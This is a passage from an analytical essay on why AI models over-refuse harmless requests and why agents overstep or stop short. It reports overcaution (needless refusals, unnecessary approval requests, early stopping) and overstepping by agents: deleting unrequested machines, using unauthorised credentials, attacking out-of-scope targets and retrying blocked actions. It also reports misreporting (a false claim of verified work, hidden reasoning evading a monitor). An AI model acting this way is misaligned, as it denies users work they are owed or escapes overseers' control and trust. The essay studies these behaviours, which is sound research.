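The table above leaves out requests that a classifier blocked. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times the share that the model refused. Counting both would give an over-refusal rate of 23.6 per cent. Over all 7,664 prompts, the classifier blocked 794 and the model refused 790. The benchmarks' creators had labelled 517 of the blocked prompts harmless. Jordan found 146 blocks for GPT-5.6-Sol, 57 for the two Gemini models together and none for GPT-5 mini.

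Claude Fable 5 shows the difference between model and classifier most clearly. Anthropic released it in June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports an over-refusal rate of 0.03 per cent for Mythos 5 without the classifiers. Fable 5's classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics, and at launch they passed such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally. Because the underlying model almost never refuses harmless questions, its own uncertainty probably did not cause the switch.

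In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The 5 per cent includes requests that the classifiers were right to catch, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also averages over people who never mention biology and people who work in it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 handed over 9 per cent of the tasks in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, but only 2 per cent of the tasks in a test of office work.

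In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5, and users saw a notice about the switch. Developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered in its place, but dropped significantly where evaluators scored refusals as failures. Anthropic's own over-refusal rate for Fable 5, 0.01 per cent, comes from tests with switching turned on, so answers from Opus 4.8 presumably didn't count as refusals.

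Anthropic's uncertainty about what users intend, rather than the model's, plays a part in these blocks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wide margin can be reasonable if misuse would do enough damage. Suppose an honest user loses 1 unit by getting a weaker model's answer and 10 by getting no answer. Suppose also that misuse would do 100,000 units of damage, and that either switching to the weaker model or refusing would prevent it. Switching is then better than answering normally if the chance of misuse is above about 1 in 100,000, and refusing is better than answering normally if it is above about 1 in 10,000. A fallback therefore justifies a wider margin, because each mistake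 does less harm. But even a wide margin does not justify blocking a question about what protein is, since the answer would be no use to an attacker.

Anthropic later reported that a cybersecurity classifier added at the end of June stopped one method of getting round the safeguards in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related switches by about 85 per cent in the company's tests, while still generally catching harmful requests and those that could serve good or bad ends. If so, most of the earlier switches happened because the boundary was badly drawn, not because the requests' purpose was hard to judge.

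The Opus 5 system card says that its classifiers block significantly less defensive security work than Fable 5's. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cybersecurity tasks. How cautious these systems are therefore depends on the developer's view of the stakes, and can change without any change in the model.

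### Learned associations with words

When a model does write its own refusal, the words in the request may have triggered it. Röttger and colleagues found that a primary cause of refusals on XSTest was *lexical overfitting*, in which models learn to refuse sentences containing words common in harmful requests. Such a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Uncertainty about the user is a poor explanation for that refusal, because anyone who understood the sentence would know what the user wanted.

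The low refusal rates on XSTest suggest that leading models have mostly lost the crudest form of this habit, although training on similar prompts could also have lowered the rates. One of Jordan's experiments is more informative. It began with 265 requests that a model had refused on some attempts and answered on others, all asking for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan had each one rewritten as a request for an explanation of the same topic and put it to the model four times. The models answered 263 of the new requests all four times. Jordan calculates that they would have done so for only about 29 if the rewriting had made no difference.

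The topic alone therefore did not cause most of the original refusals. But the rewriting changed both the wording and what the user would receive, so phrases typical of requests for instructions could still have caused them. Rewording the requests while still asking for the same thing would test this, but Jordan notes that nobody has yet run this control.

Jordan also cites some evidence from inside the models. Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal separately from how harmful a request is. If so, a model could refuse a request that it does not represent as harmful, which an agent that refused because of possible harm would have no reason to do.

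### Refusing a lawyer

In October 2026, Kucherenko and colleagues reported that language models can refuse more harmless requests when users say who they are and why they need help, even though this should make the users' intentions clearer. They tested four models small enough for a court or law firm to run on its own computers, which keeps confidential cases in-house. They took 200 harmless prompts from each of five OR-Bench categories, such as violence and illegal activity, and sent them with and without an introduction in which the user claimed to be either a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court.

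In English, both introductions significantly raised refusals by Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, and the supreme court usually raised them more. Qwen 3 was the exception. It refused only 21 of 1,000 prompts without an introduction, and the introductions made no significant difference. Kucherenko and colleagues then repeated the supreme-court version in French and German. Averaged over the five categories, the refusal rates were:

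| Model | French, no introduction | French, supreme court | German, no introduction | German, supreme court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 46.4% | 16.4% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% | 12.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.6% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.6% |

The team also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments. With the supreme-court introduction, Llama's refusal rate on the English versions rose from 18.8 to 69.0 per cent. Gemma and Qwen refused almost none of the paragraphs with or without the introduction.

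An agent that was weighing the user's intentions could, in principle, behave like this. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if the user is honest and −50 if the user is malicious, while a refusal is worth 0. Answering is better as long as the chance of malice is below about 2 per cent. The agent starts with a credence in malice of 1 per cent, so answering has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, and it answers. Now suppose the user claims to be a lawyer. Anyone can make that claim, and people with something to hide may make it more often. If malicious users are three times as likely as honest ones to make it, the claim raises the agent's credence in malice to 2.9 per cent, and it should refuse. If they are a third as likely, the credence falls to about 0.3 per cent, and answering is worth 0.83.

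This suspicion would not explain the rest of the results well, though. Kucherenko and colleagues also tried a well-known type of *jailbreak* (a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training) that told the model the usual restrictions did not apply. That is much stronger evidence of bad intent than a job title, yet Gemma and Apertus refused more often after the legal introductions than after the jailbreak. Apertus also became far more likely to refuse in French but barely changed in German, although a lawyer is no more suspicious in one language than in the other. It is also hard to see why a request to summarise a court judgment should be more worrying when it comes from someone who works for a supreme court.

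Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that these prompts are already close to what safety training teaches models to refuse, and that adding the introduction is enough to trigger a refusal. A learned association between claims of authority and attempted misuse would fit the evidence better than a judgement about the particular user. They also cite a 2026 study by Campbell and colleagues, which found that models refused cybersecurity defenders more often when the defenders said they were authorised.

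These results come from small models, and larger ones may treat context differently. The Opus 5 system card describes almost the reverse problem. When testers presented a harmful request as fiction, role-play or a mock-up, Opus 5 was more willing to help than it might otherwise have been. In one child-safety test, its behaviour did change with the evidence about the user. It treated a request for research as well-intentioned and refused only when later messages made bad intent apparent.

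### Signs of genuine doubt

If a model refuses because it doubts the user's intentions, evidence about those intentions should affect whether it refuses. Job titles are not ideal for testing this, because dishonest users can claim them as easily as honest ones. A better test would compare an unsupported claim with something harder to fake, such as a credential the developer has checked. A model that weighs intent should respond more to the credential, while one that reacts to the words "lawyer" or "authorised" would respond to both equally.

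Jordan varied who would benefit from a request. In 88 matched pairs, Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8 per cent of the versions that would help other people and 76.5 per cent of those that served the user's own interests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the model was judging intentions, because a selfish purpose is not necessarily harmful.

Refusals also depend on context that provides very little information about the user. In Jordan's main experiment, nine models answered 60 questions of the form "which airline has the worst safety culture, in your opinion?" Haiku 4.5 answered 29.8 per cent of the time when the question came first, but only 0.3 per cent of the time when the user had first asked a neutral factual question on the same subject. The rate fell for all the other models too.

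An extreme opening request had opposite effects on different models. The user first demanded a complete ranking that the model would declare objectively correct, and said that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. Opus 5 then answered the milder question 65.8 per cent of the time, up from 29.3 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7 to 1.7 per cent. Jordan tentatively suggests that models try to stay consistent with what they have just refused, which has little to do with the user's purpose.

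These questions do not directly test uncertainty about objectives, however. Jordan had two AI coders read one refusal for each of the 60 questions, and they agreed that in 53 the model objected that it lacked the knowledge to do more than guess, which is doubt about the facts. In a separate sample of 20 refusals from the public benchmarks, a single AI coder judged that every one objected to the request as wrong in itself. A stated reason may not be the real cause, and models are poor judges of what they will refuse. When Jordan asked Opus 5 to write questions that it would decline, it declined only 22.5 per cent of them. It declined 70 per cent of those written by GPT-5.6-Sol, which had seen examples of what Opus 5 had refused and answered.

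Another test is whether refusals depend on the stakes. In the example of the lawyer, an agent with a 2.9 per cent credence in malice should refuse if misuse would do 50 units of damage but answer if it would do 10. Jordan's rewriting experiment fits this pattern, since working instructions can usually do more damage than an explanation, but it also fits a fixed rule against writing certain kinds of instructions. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing only the possible damage and keeping the form of the request the same, for example by asking how to open a locked diary and how to open a locked medicine cabinet. If doubt causes the refusals, they should become more likely as the possible damage grows, even when the user seems equally trustworthy.

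Whether an agent can ask the user a question should also affect whether it refuses. Most over-refusal benchmarks send a single prompt and score the reply, so they cannot show whether an answer from the user would have changed the outcome. In the example, if users always told the truth, asking would let the agent help every well-meaning user and refuse every malicious one. Asking would then be worth 0.97, minus any penalty for the interruption, compared with 0 for refusing outright.

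But the off-switch game's case for asking assumes a person who wants the agent to succeed, and a malicious user will lie. If honest and malicious users would give the same reassuring reply, asking is useless, and an uncertain agent may be right to refuse without doing so. A fair test would therefore let the model ask questions that only an honest user could easily answer, or offer a narrower answer that would satisfy an honest user but be little help to a malicious one. If uncertainty causes the refusals, the model should refuse less often, asking questions when the replies would be informative and answering the request when the replies are good. A model that refused just as often in every version of the test would be applying a fixed policy to the topic, even if it said that it was unsure what the user intended.

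## Why language-model agents overstep instructions or stop short

A model that accepts a request can still fail while carrying it out, especially if it works as an agent that runs commands and changes files over many steps. It can *overreach*, which means taking actions beyond what its user authorised or intended. It can also stop before the work is done, or ask permission for steps that its instructions already cover. These failures resemble recklessness and freezing. Doubt about what the user wants could lead to either, but the laboratories' own records suggest that it is only part of the explanation.

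### Overreach in the laboratories' records

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes a user who authorised Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol looked in one place and could not find machines with those names. Without asking, it picked three others, shut down programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that it might have destroyed unsaved work on one of the machines, and it stopped when the user objected.

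Suppose the payoffs were those of the storage example, where a correct deletion gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 200. Sol would have needed to be more than 95 per cent sure that the user meant the machines it chose. The missing names should have made it less sure, because they suggested that it was looking in the wrong place, and it could have asked the user in a single message.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to overeagerness to finish the task and partly to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model assumes it may do anything the user has not "explicitly and unambiguously" prohibited. In another case, a user asked Sol to keep an object-tracking job running, and Sol did so with login credentials the user had not authorised it to use. Sol also wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not.

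An automated monitor reads the agent's reasoning and rates each case from 0 to 4. Most cases get a low rating, such as those where the agent overstated its success. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. This is close to judging recklessness by a reasonable person's credences. Level 4 requires a broader misaligned plan behind the behaviour, so an agent that destroyed a company's records through carelessness would still get a 3.

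To estimate how a new model will behave before its release, OpenAI replays coding tasks that its employees gave to earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the procedure for the next model, GPT-6 Astra:

1. OpenAI takes a past task and keeps the conversation up to the agent's final turn.
2. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce their own version of that turn.
3. Another language model simulates the responses of the software tools, so the agents can't damage real systems.
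4. The monitor classifies each version by type and severity.

To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed a judge model the original turn and Astra's simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated turn 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it could not tell them apart. The method had predicted that Sol would show more level 3 behaviour than its predecessor, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when employees began using Sol.

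The comparison of Sol and Astra covered 54,218 tasks:

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Neither model received a level 4 flag. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags at level 3 or above. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer level 3 flags, which suggests that it did not behave better only because it more often suspected a test.

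A harder problem is that the monitor judges the agents by their written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Overreach that the monitor missed could therefore account for some of the apparent improvement. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because Astra also did better in tests that scored the agents' actions.

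Astra's rate is about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks. That is low for one user, but an organisation that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would expect about six flags a day. The simulation also covered only one turn of each task, and a long session gives an agent more chances to overstep. OpenAI cautions that its employees' use differs from its customers', so the figures do not directly measure the risk outside the company.

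Astra's flagged cases still fit the explanation that models are overeager and read instructions permissively. When a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, it used a service's credentials to read private messages. Another user asked for an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though it was flagged less often overall.

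Anthropic has reported similar behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. According to a passage reproduced in the forum post *claude mythos preview system card*, the model's rare failures generally involved "reckless" measures to complete a difficult task a user had set. Anthropic had often given this model more access and less supervision than earlier models, so a failure of the same kind could do more damage.

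Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, about the same rate as Mythos 5. These attempts served the user's task rather than some independent goal. Anthropic's rate is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.063 per cent, because it covers a narrower kind of behaviour and counts single outputs instead of tasks.

### Misreading the user or ignoring a limit

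An agent might overstep because it is falsely confident about what the user wants, or because it knows of a limit and disregards it. A clearer instruction should prevent most oversteps that come from false confidence, but far fewer when the agent already understands the limit.

Capable models sometimes misread instructions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it also chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. An agent that makes such a mistake can overstep while believing it is doing what the user asked.

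An experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in OpenAI's system card for Astra, shows how much the wording of instructions can matter. The institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

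The clearer wording therefore prevented about 97 per cent of the attacks, as one would expect if Astra had been treating silence as permission. But in a set of runs especially likely to lead to such attacks, Astra's reasoning always considered the scope. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent), including when it had recognised them as automated.

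In those cases, the agent noticed its doubt, saw that it needed an answer and acted without one, so "false confidence" is a poor description. No one had clearly told it to stay out, either. The evidence would be weaker if Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were simulated. Astra often considered in its reasoning that they might be, and the institute has not established how much this affected its actions.

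OpenAI tested Sol and Astra under limits that were more explicit in some situations than in others. The table shows the share of runs at the highest reasoning setting in which each model tried to get past the limit.

| Limit | How explicit it was | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer had refused an action | The refusal ruled out similar attempts | 5% | 0% |
| A barrier at work, such as an access error | Implied by the barrier | 64% | 19% |
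| Systems outside the target of a very hard cybersecurity problem | The model was expected to infer it | 55.4% | 0% |

Sol overstepped far less often when a message told it to stop. This comparison supports the same conclusion as the institute's experiment, but it is weaker evidence because the tests differ in other ways. An access error may mean that the user is not allowed to do something or that the agent has used the wrong route. Astra could not have practised on the first two tests, because they were created after it finished training. OpenAI notes that the absence of attacks in the third test does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

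Sol's 5 per cent is still hard to attribute to a misunderstanding. The reviewer had refused the action and told the agent not to try anything substantially similar, but in most of these cases the agent tried something similar anyway. Doubt about the user's wishes can't explain the false claim about the equation either, because nobody needs to specify that a research draft should be true.

Concealing an action is also stronger evidence than the action itself that an agent knew someone would object. Anthropic reports that earlier versions of Mythos Preview seemed, in rare cases, to obscure the excessive measures they had taken. However, an agent that does this might have learned to give favourable reports without considering anyone's objections.

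Tests in simulated workplaces suggest that missing rules account for much of Sol's overreach. OpenAI gave the models ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but always left a safe way to finish the task. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8 per cent of cases. A written policy on when to get the user's approval reduced this to 8.0 per cent, and reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. Astra's rate of unintended outcomes was 3.4 per cent without the policy and 3.0 per cent with it.

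An agent with accurate beliefs can also overstep if it values finishing a task too highly. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the user wants some files deleted. If deleting them gains 10 points when the user wants it and loses 200 when the user doesn't, the agent should leave them alone. But if training has taught it to value a finished task at 1,000 points instead of 10, it will delete the files whenever it thinks the chance is above about 17 per cent. Better information about its own uncertainty would not stop it, because its mistake is in how much it values finishing.

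OpenAI suspects that Sol's level 3 behaviour increased partly because Sol is more persistent than its predecessor at the highest reasoning settings. It also found that instructions emphasising persistence can make the problem worse. These instructions contain no new information about which machines or credentials the agent may use, but they could change how it interprets the user's wishes, since a user who demands persistence may seem willing to accept more risk.

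### Guessing when instructions are unclear

Users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents handle harmless but incomplete requests to maintain software systems. They mention a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent was reportedly working on a test environment but deleted the database customers relied on and its backups. The instruction had not limited the agent to the test environment.

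The benchmark has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. Each comes with 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in three ways:

- how clearly they state the intended action
- how precisely they identify the target
- how much damage a mistake could do

The environment and the correct action stayed the same across versions of a task, so any differences in results must have come from the wording. The agents did not need approval for individual steps. A program compared the system before and after each task. It counted a *safe success* only if the agent had taken the correct action on the correct target and done nothing more. An agent *overstepped* if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

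Ji and colleagues tested three models in three *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Some runs fit none of the categories below, so the rows do not add up to 100 per cent.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked | Refused | Stopped without acting or asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 0% | 7.0% |
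| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 0% | 4.2% |

When the agents acted, they overstepped in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also the most oversteps, because it acted in 83 per cent of runs and rarely asked. It would have ranked first on a test that counted only completed tasks.

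Vagueness about the target did the most harm. When the instruction named one exact object, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. When the description was vaguest and fitted several objects, only 8.6 per cent were, and the agents changed a wrong object in 75.1 per cent. Even then, every combination acted in more than a third of its runs. The agents could often work out the intended action if they knew its target, and vague wording about the action mattered less, reducing safe successes from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent.

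In the experiment, the agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0 per cent when it described a shared or live one. Agents that gave their doubts more weight when more damage was possible would have acted less often on the shared or live systems. These agents behaved much like ones that follow their most likely hypothesis and ignore what they could lose if it is wrong.

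However, only the wording of the instruction changed. An agent that inspected the system would have found the same objects in both cases, and might reasonably have trusted what it found over what the instruction implied. A stronger test would also change the system, so that a mistake in one version would affect other people.

Similarly, the agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the possible damage had little effect on how often they asked. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target gives an agent an obvious question, such as which of four branches the user meant, whereas a dangerous setting gives it no missing fact to ask about. An agent that values answers correctly would still ask more in dangerous settings, because the same answer prevents a larger loss.

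The harness also affected how often a model asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but in only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a dedicated tool for it. The instructions were identical in both harnesses, so the threefold difference probably doesn't reflect how uncertain the model was about them.

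None of these models was among the leaders in late 2026, and the benchmark accepts only one action as correct in each task, so it may penalise some reasonable alternatives. The leading agents completed most tasks on VeriHarm-Bench but often caused side effects, so the problem is probably not confined to weaker models.

An agent that questioned every instruction would catch all the vague ones but also ask needlessly about all the complete ones, so asking often doesn't show that an agent can judge when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to ask for missing information, and tests it on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked about 85.6 per cent of the vague ones. Across both types, it correctly judged whether it needed to ask 83.95 per cent of the time. Other methods with similar rates of asking about vague instructions differed substantially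 in overall accuracy.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests how well a coding agent clarifies incomplete requirements by questioning a simulated client before it writes any software. A supervising program checks that the client's replies are accurate and don't reveal more than the agent asked for. The agent gets separate scores for the software and for what it learned about the requirements, so evaluators can distinguish an agent that failed to ask from one that asked well but wrote bad code.

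*ClarEval* (2026) makes clear coding problems ambiguous, for example by removing the central logic, and tells the agent to ask when it lacks critical details. SWE-Clar's instructions also require the agent to clarify important points. These tests measure how well an agent finds missing information when told to look for it, whereas the agents in Ji and colleagues' experiment had to notice for themselves that something was missing.

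### Stopping early and asking too much

Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes how the model sometimes stops short on long tasks. It may end its turn with a list of what remains or an offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at the low and medium *effort* settings, which make the model think less and use fewer tokens (units of text).

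Uncertainty about what the user wants is a poor explanation for most of these stops, because the user has already asked for the whole task and a timeout adds no information about their wishes. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it should continue, and that continuing gains 10 points if it is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. Asking first would avoid the loss in the 1 per cent of cases where continuing is wrong, which adds only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 points on average. Almost any interruption would outweigh that gain, and if the user has left the agent to work overnight, stopping to ask could waste hours.

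Anthropic also lists agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work, and describes this as caution piling up. Its advice for the model's problems includes removing lines from the notes and rules that agents carry. Caution could build up if an agent records a new rule whenever someone objects to something it did. With ten such rules, each independently applying to 10 per cent of harmless steps, the agent would ask for approval on about 65 per cent of them. This could happen even if each rule was sensible when the agent wrote it and the current user's wishes were clear.

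Another of Anthropic's examples more plausibly involves real doubt about authority. A coding agent may report problems in nearby code without fixing them, or copy existing code instead of merging the duplicates. Anthropic advises telling the agent who owns the code. Ownership matters because changing a colleague's files without permission would be overreaching, but leaving the user's own faulty code alone might be too timid. If knowing who owns the code changes what the agent does, it was probably missing a fact it needed.

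OpenAI has built a test of whether an agent asks for confirmation needlessly, which OpenAI treats as a way of avoiding a task. The agent fails if it asks for permission when it could proceed and no policy or ambiguity requires it to ask. OpenAI used the test to measure how well a monitor could detect this behaviour from the agent's reasoning, so the results do not show how often the behaviour occurs.

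That definition rightly excludes questions that a policy requires. OpenAI's confirmation policy, for example, requires its models to get approval before some purchases and messages, even when they are sure what the user wants. Harnesses can also require approval for individual actions. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts. Such prompts, like refusals by a classifier, may be weak evidence of the model's own uncertainty.

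A high approval rate also doesn't show that the requests were needless. Suppose each request subtracts 2 points, and each of the 7 per cent of actions that users don't approve would have lost 200. Asking about every action then avoids an average loss of 0.07 × 200 = 14 points, which far exceeds the 2 points subtracted. If each of those actions would have lost only 5 points, asking avoids an average loss of 0.35, and the agent does better to go ahead without asking. These figures assume that users read the requests, and people who approve almost everything may have stopped reading them.

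Unfinished research tasks are particularly hard to interpret, because an agent may abandon them for several reasons. Anthropic deliberately limits Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, and the Anthropic system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treats these limits as similar to the model's other safeguards. The model may therefore leave an AI-research task unfinished because of an intended restriction. The guide to Fable 5.2 likewise covers safeguard refusals separately from early stopping.

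An agent may also stop short because the work is too hard. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development, though METR was uncertain. An agent that gives up on an open-ended research problem may have reached the limit of its abilities. Lack of ability is a much less convincing explanation when a model capable of such work stops at a timeout.

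The same model can also do both too much and too little. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2 sometimes starts more *subagents* (additional agents that work on parts of a task) than the task needs. A user might see it delegate too much and still stop before finishing the work, which a single setting for caution could not easily explain.

Reasoning effort may contribute to both failures. OpenAI suspects that persistence at the highest reasoning settings increased Sol's overreach, while Anthropic finds that early stopping is more common at lower effort. Extra reasoning might help an agent understand the request, but it might also make the agent keep going when it should ask. These observations come from different companies' models, so they don't show that one mechanism causes both problems. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same tasks at every effort setting and recording its estimate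 of what the user wants, along with how often it oversteps or stops early. If its behaviour changed but its estimates didn't, something other than uncertainty about the objective would have to be causing the change.

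## Whether excessive caution and overreach can be reduced together

Making a model more cautious may lead it to refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how well radar operators could tell aircraft from noise, explains when this trade-off is unavoidable.

### Two errors and one threshold

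Suppose each request gives a model one reading of how harmful it seems. Readings for harmless requests have a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Readings for harmful requests have the same spread but a mean of d. The two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. If the model refuses every request with a reading above t, then

share of harmless requests refused = 1 − Φ(t)

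share of harmful requests missed = Φ(t − d)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

| Distance d | Threshold t | False refusals | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (midpoint) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.5 (midpoint) | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, whereas increasing the distance can reduce both. The same model describes an agent deciding whether to take an action its user may not have authorised. In this case, a missed harm means the agent oversteps, and a false refusal means it stops needlessly.

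The best threshold depends on what each error costs and how common harmful requests are. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, M the loss from answering a harmful one and F the loss from refusing a harmless one. At a reading of x, refusing is better if

p × f₁(x) × M > (1 − p) × f₀(x) × F

where f₁ and f₀ are the probability densities of harmful and harmless readings. For these two distributions, f₁(x)/f₀(x) = exp(dx − d²/2). Taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

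t = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)]

The first term is the midpoint. The second makes the model stricter when harmful requests are more common or more damaging, and more permissive when needless refusals do more harm. This rule is the same as maximising expected value, but written in terms of readings instead of credences.

In the earlier lawyer example, refusing an honest user lost 1 unit, answering a malicious one lost 50, and 1 per cent of users were malicious. The table gives the best thresholds for those figures and for misuse that does twenty times as much damage.

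| Loss from misuse | Distance d | Best threshold | False refusals | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.34 | 9.0% | 25.5% |
| 50 | 3 | 1.73 | 4.2% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 2 | −0.16 | 56.2% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.73 | 23.3% | 1.2% |

At the higher stakes, a model that is poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones should refuse more than half of the harmless ones. By its own credences and stakes, it has no better action, so these refusals don't count as freezing. A high over-refusal rate may therefore be due to the model's difficulty telling requests apart rather than its developer's choice of the wrong threshold.

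A developer should not always use better discrimination to reduce both errors. If misuse lost 15,000 units, increasing the distance from 2 to 3 would lower the optimal rate of false refusals from 93 to 57 per cent but raise that of missed harms from 0.02 to 0.08 per cent. The old threshold was very strict to compensate for the model's poor ability to tell requests apart.

Instructions to be careful and wider classifier margins mainly move the threshold for acting, which reduces one error at the expense of the other. Better training data and more information about the user can reduce both excessive caution and overreach, because they can increase the distance between the evidence the model sees when it should act and when it shouldn't. Suppose this distance is 2 standard deviations and the threshold is at the midpoint, so that each error rate is 15.9 per cent. If asking a question gives the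 model a second reading, independent of the first and equally informative, the distance grows by a factor of √2. With the threshold still at the midpoint, each error rate falls to 7.9 per cent.

### Giving a partial answer

A model can also make its mistakes less serious without getting better at telling honest requests from malicious ones. Suppose a full answer is worth 1 unit to an honest user but does 50 units of harm if the user is malicious, while an overview of the topic is worth 0.6 units and does 2 units of harm. The overview is then the best choice whenever the chance of malice is between about 0.8 and 23 per cent. A model that can only answer fully or refuse has to refuse once the chance exceeds 2 per cent.

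Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to give such answers. Their paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, begins with a failure of the older method, which taught models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3 gave full specifications for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

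The new method, *safe completion*, judges the response instead. The model first learns from examples that answer in full, give only general guidance, or refuse and suggest alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by

reward = helpfulness × safety

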